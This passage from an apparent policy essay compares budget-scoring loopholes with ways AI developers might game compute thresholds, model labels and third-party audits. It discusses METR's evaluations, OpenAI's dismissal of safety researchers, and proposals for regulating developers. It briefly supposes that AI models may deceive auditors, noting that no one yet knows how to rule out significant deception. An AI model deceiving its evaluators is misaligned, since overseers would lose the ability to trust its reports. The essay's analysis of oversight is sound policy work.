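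Anyone can compare a bill with its score, but Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information about AI models rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test, or whether someone softened or withheld a bad result. A short list of known design-arounds is therefore less reassuring in AI than in budgeting.

Technical progress can also look like avoidance. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. Extra computation per request made the o1 models much better at mathematics and coding, and rivals such as Google and DeepSeek soon adopted the same approach. But an outsider might have suspected that OpenAI had designed the models to stay under a regulatory threshold. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill with a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, the same month o1 came out. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the bill would almost certainly not have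 covered o1-mini, a smaller version that outperformed many leading models at coding.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that when progress came mainly from bigger training runs, regulators could follow it by tracking who was using large amounts of compute and energy. They lose that ability when methods change like this. Budgeting has no equivalent change, since moving a payment from October to September is never a technical advance. A new due date just inside the window is therefore much better evidence of motive than a model just below a compute threshold.

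### Ignoring changes that lack a purpose

A rule against timing shifts gives no credit for savings that come only from moving a date. A similar rule for AI would give no credit for cutting training compute in ways that leave the model just as capable. Pistillo and Villalobos propose something close to this. When one model is built by reusing another, they want regulators to allow for a saving in training compute of up to tenfold. A student model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ operations could then be counted as having used 2 × 10²⁵, which exceeds the EU threshold. They recommend similar allowances for model expansion and for models that use a lot of compute when they run. The EU counts some of the compute behind reused models but has not adopted these multipliers.

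Much of the burden would fall on developers that weren't trying to avoid the threshold, because distillation is an ordinary way to make a cheap model. With a tenfold multiplier, a student trained with 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations would exceed the threshold, even though Heim and Koessler estimate that this much computing costs only about $800,000. Developers could also dispute the multiplier. The 60 percent saving in one of Pistillo and Villalobos's examples implies a factor of only 2.5, which would reduce the first student's count to 5 × 10²⁴. Anyone who invented a new shortcut would benefit until regulators added it to the list.

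The same idea works better for labels. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, a developer might have to disclose any major decision likely to bring a large gain in ability or a substantial added risk of severe harm, whether the company called it a new model, an update or a new way of training. Google's "experimental" label would then not have affected when it had to disclose. A developer could still claim that a change was too small to count, or divide a large change into several small ones.

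### Looking past the date of the assessment

The closest AI version of a second-decade estimate is a forecast of when a developer's models will reach the next level of risk. METR's (2025) template for safety frameworks under the EU's Code of Practice includes a section for these timelines. Such forecasts take little effort to write, but a developer could choose a distant date and face no penalty for being wrong. If its forecasts were unbiased, its models would reach a new level before the forecast date about as often as after it, and five early arrivals in a row would happen by chance only about 3 percent of the time. Checking forecasts this way is slow, and it could mislead because one unexpected speedup could make several forecasts miss together.

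CBO sometimes estimates what a bill would cost if its temporary provisions became permanent. AI developers similarly set limits they may later lift, such as offering a model only to selected customers or capping the compute for each request. An AI version of this estimate would include test results with and without those limits. OpenAI's risk levels do part of this, because they describe what a model can do before the company adds safeguards. No general rule seems to require results under the looser limits a company may adopt later.

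The extra tests could be expensive. A test with 1,000 tasks at $1 each costs $1,000 under the normal limit, but $100,000 with 100 times the compute. The developer could also choose which limits to lift, just as someone has to choose which tax cuts an if-extended estimate treats as permanent.

Scorekeepers record a loan's expected lifetime cost at the start. Insurance comes closest to this in AI, because insurers must price future harm in advance. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments settle whether insurers may exclude AI risks, and that public buyers require frontier developers to have explicit coverage for those risks.

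Lifetime cost carries over to AI less well than the other budget remedies. Suppose a model will be in use for four years, with a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $5 billion in damage. The expected cost is $20 million. If the yearly chance is one in 100, the expected cost is $200 million, and if it is one in 10,000, only $2 million. Scorekeepers can estimate defaults from many past loans, but there is no comparable record of AI disasters. A developer would naturally argue for the lowest figure, and the worst harms would cost more than any insurer could pay.

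### Moving the boundary

Some AI laws already let the boundary move. According to the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models instead of by a fixed figure, and SB 53 requires a yearly reassessment. The think tank wants Congress to go further and have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a changing definition based on dangerous capabilities.

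Brundage and colleagues would apply the idea to audit findings. Auditors would state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer held. For example, if auditors judged a model safe because only employees could use it, their finding would lapse as soon as the company gave customers access. This would solve much of the problem with reports that are six months old. But someone has to notice that an assumption has failed, and the company will usually know first.

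A moving boundary makes planning harder, since a developer could start a training run under one threshold and finish it under another. US agencies that update a definition may also face legal challenges. Bullock and colleagues (2024) note in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* that courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, and now expect Congress to speak clearly before an agency decides a question of major importance.

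A definition tied to the leading models can also stop covering a model that is still dangerous. Brundage and colleagues count a system as "frontier" if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon might no longer qualify after 13 months, even though it is just as dangerous. A developer could also hold a model back until better ones appeared, then release it with fewer obligations.

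### An independent scorekeeper

Sarin attributes the influence of CBO and the other scorekeepers to their reputation for neutrality. Legislators kept asking for scores even after many of the rules requiring them had weakened. But the scorekeepers follow rules written by the legislators they serve, so they make their estimates independently but don't control the method. Outside AI evaluators have more freedom to choose their methods but much less secure access to what they assess.

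| | CBO scoring a bill | METR at Anthropic, fall 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | The public text of the bill | Private company data and interviews |
| Why the assessment happens | The law requires it for most bills | The company agreed to it |
| Who pays | Congress | METR's donors, with free use of Anthropic's models |
| Who can withhold evidence from the public | Sponsors can't hide the text of a bill | Anthropic could redact any non-public information |
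| What a bad result leads to | A possible objection, which Congress can waive | Whatever Anthropic decides its policy requires |

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staffed the project with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment from Anthropic and used the free access mostly to analyze data. On its website, METR says it gets similar help from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, some of which it uses for its own research and engineering. It has a conflict-of-interest policy. Donations pay for its work, so it depends on the companies mainly for access, which they can refuse next time.

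METR could tell readers that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether its findings depended on that evidence. Such disclosure lets readers know they haven't seen everything, but they still have to trust METR about what is missing. Some redactions matter less. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, states that the redacted material was not important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

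OpenAI says outside assessors help protect it against "self-confirmation," though their work is subject to confidentiality and publication terms. In May 2026 it published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, which recommends how to design these evaluations. Its advice may be sound, but Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should be able to set their own criteria instead of just checking the methods a company has chosen.

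Evaluators also depend on their contacts inside the company. By October 1, 2026, OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang from its safety team. Forlini reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the attack independently.

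OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini there had been a pattern of misconduct and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face attack. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." The company has not disclosed the specific violations.

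The three gave a different account in a letter published on October 8 and in separate posts. Korbak said OpenAI told him, in person but not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He replied publicly that his job was to talk to METR. According to Wang, OpenAI told her it was firing her for accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

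Outsiders can't tell from these statements which account is right. Companies have good reasons to protect sensitive information, and the dismissals did not prevent METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, which had already been published in late August. In their letter, the three feared that OpenAI might later use the firings to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much less access. Whatever OpenAI intended, employees may now be more cautious with evaluators. CBO is less exposed to this problem because it can read the bill itself.

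Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, work under standard contracts and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard contracts matter because companies could otherwise look for a lenient auditor. If each of five auditors independently had a 30 percent chance of approving a weak safety case, a company that could try all five would have an 83 percent chance of at least one approval. Brundage and colleagues also want a body to supervise the auditors, like the US board that oversees auditors of public companies. Several contributors work for groups that already evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in the idea as well as experience.

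They also propose four levels of assurance, so that readers know how much an audit can establish. The lowest matches the best current practice. At the second, their near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors would see more private information and rely less on a company's word. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception, but nobody yet knows how to do that in practice.

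According to Lawfare, the US executive branch is considering another model, an industry body that would write binding rules for all frontier developers and enforce them under government supervision. Companies would have a say in the rules, as members of Congress do in budgeting, but no single company could waive them. The main danger is that the industry would capture the body. Lawfare argues that careful design of the body's governance and its relationship with the supervising agency can limit that risk.

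### Regulating developers instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid many disputes about models by regulating the companies that make them. Their sample wording would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. These developers might have to report regularly whether they had found major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in any model they were training, storing or using, and how they had tested for them.

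A developer could then no longer reduce its duties by splitting a training run in two, keeping a teacher model private or calling a release experimental. The law could also cover risks that don't come from a single model, such as weak protection of research secrets. SB 53's revenue test is a partial step in this direction. METR has similarly planned regular assessments of whole companies instead of single models.

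A company might try to stay below an annual spending limit of $1 billion by dividing itself into firms that each spend less. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related firms as one, and that an attempt would be obvious because the United States has only about five to ten frontier developers. Delaying purchases until the next calendar year is a smaller loophole. A developer that would otherwise spend $1.1 billion could delay $150 million of purchases from December to January and spend only $950 million. To stay below the limit the following year, it would have to delay even more. This might keep a developer close to the limit below it for a year, but would not help one that spends several billion.

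A harder objection is that smaller companies may eventually be able to build dangerous models cheaply. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer, so some rules would still have to apply to models. After writing the proposal, Ball joined OpenAI, where he is head of strategic futures according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The proposal would regulate large developers such as OpenAI.

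### The case for predictable rules

Many of these remedies make rules harder to predict or more expensive to follow, so it may be reasonable to accept some gaming instead. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, lists ease of measurement as one advantage of a compute threshold. Companies can plan around a known number more easily than around an official's future judgment. Officials with wide discretion may also favor some companies or give in to political pressure.

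How much gaming is acceptable depends on who does it. Suppose a testing rule should cover 30 developers and three avoid it. If those three are no riskier than the rest, regulators still see nine-tenths of the risk. But avoidance may not be random. Von Hagen and Wolff found signs of hidden borrowing mainly among the European governments with the most reason to hide it. If developers avoid testing because they expect their models to fail, those three could account for most of the risk.

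The EU's combination of a fixed threshold and a power to designate other models is a sensible compromise. Most developers can rely on the threshold, and the law is less predictable mainly for developers just under the threshold, who also have the most to gain from gaming it.
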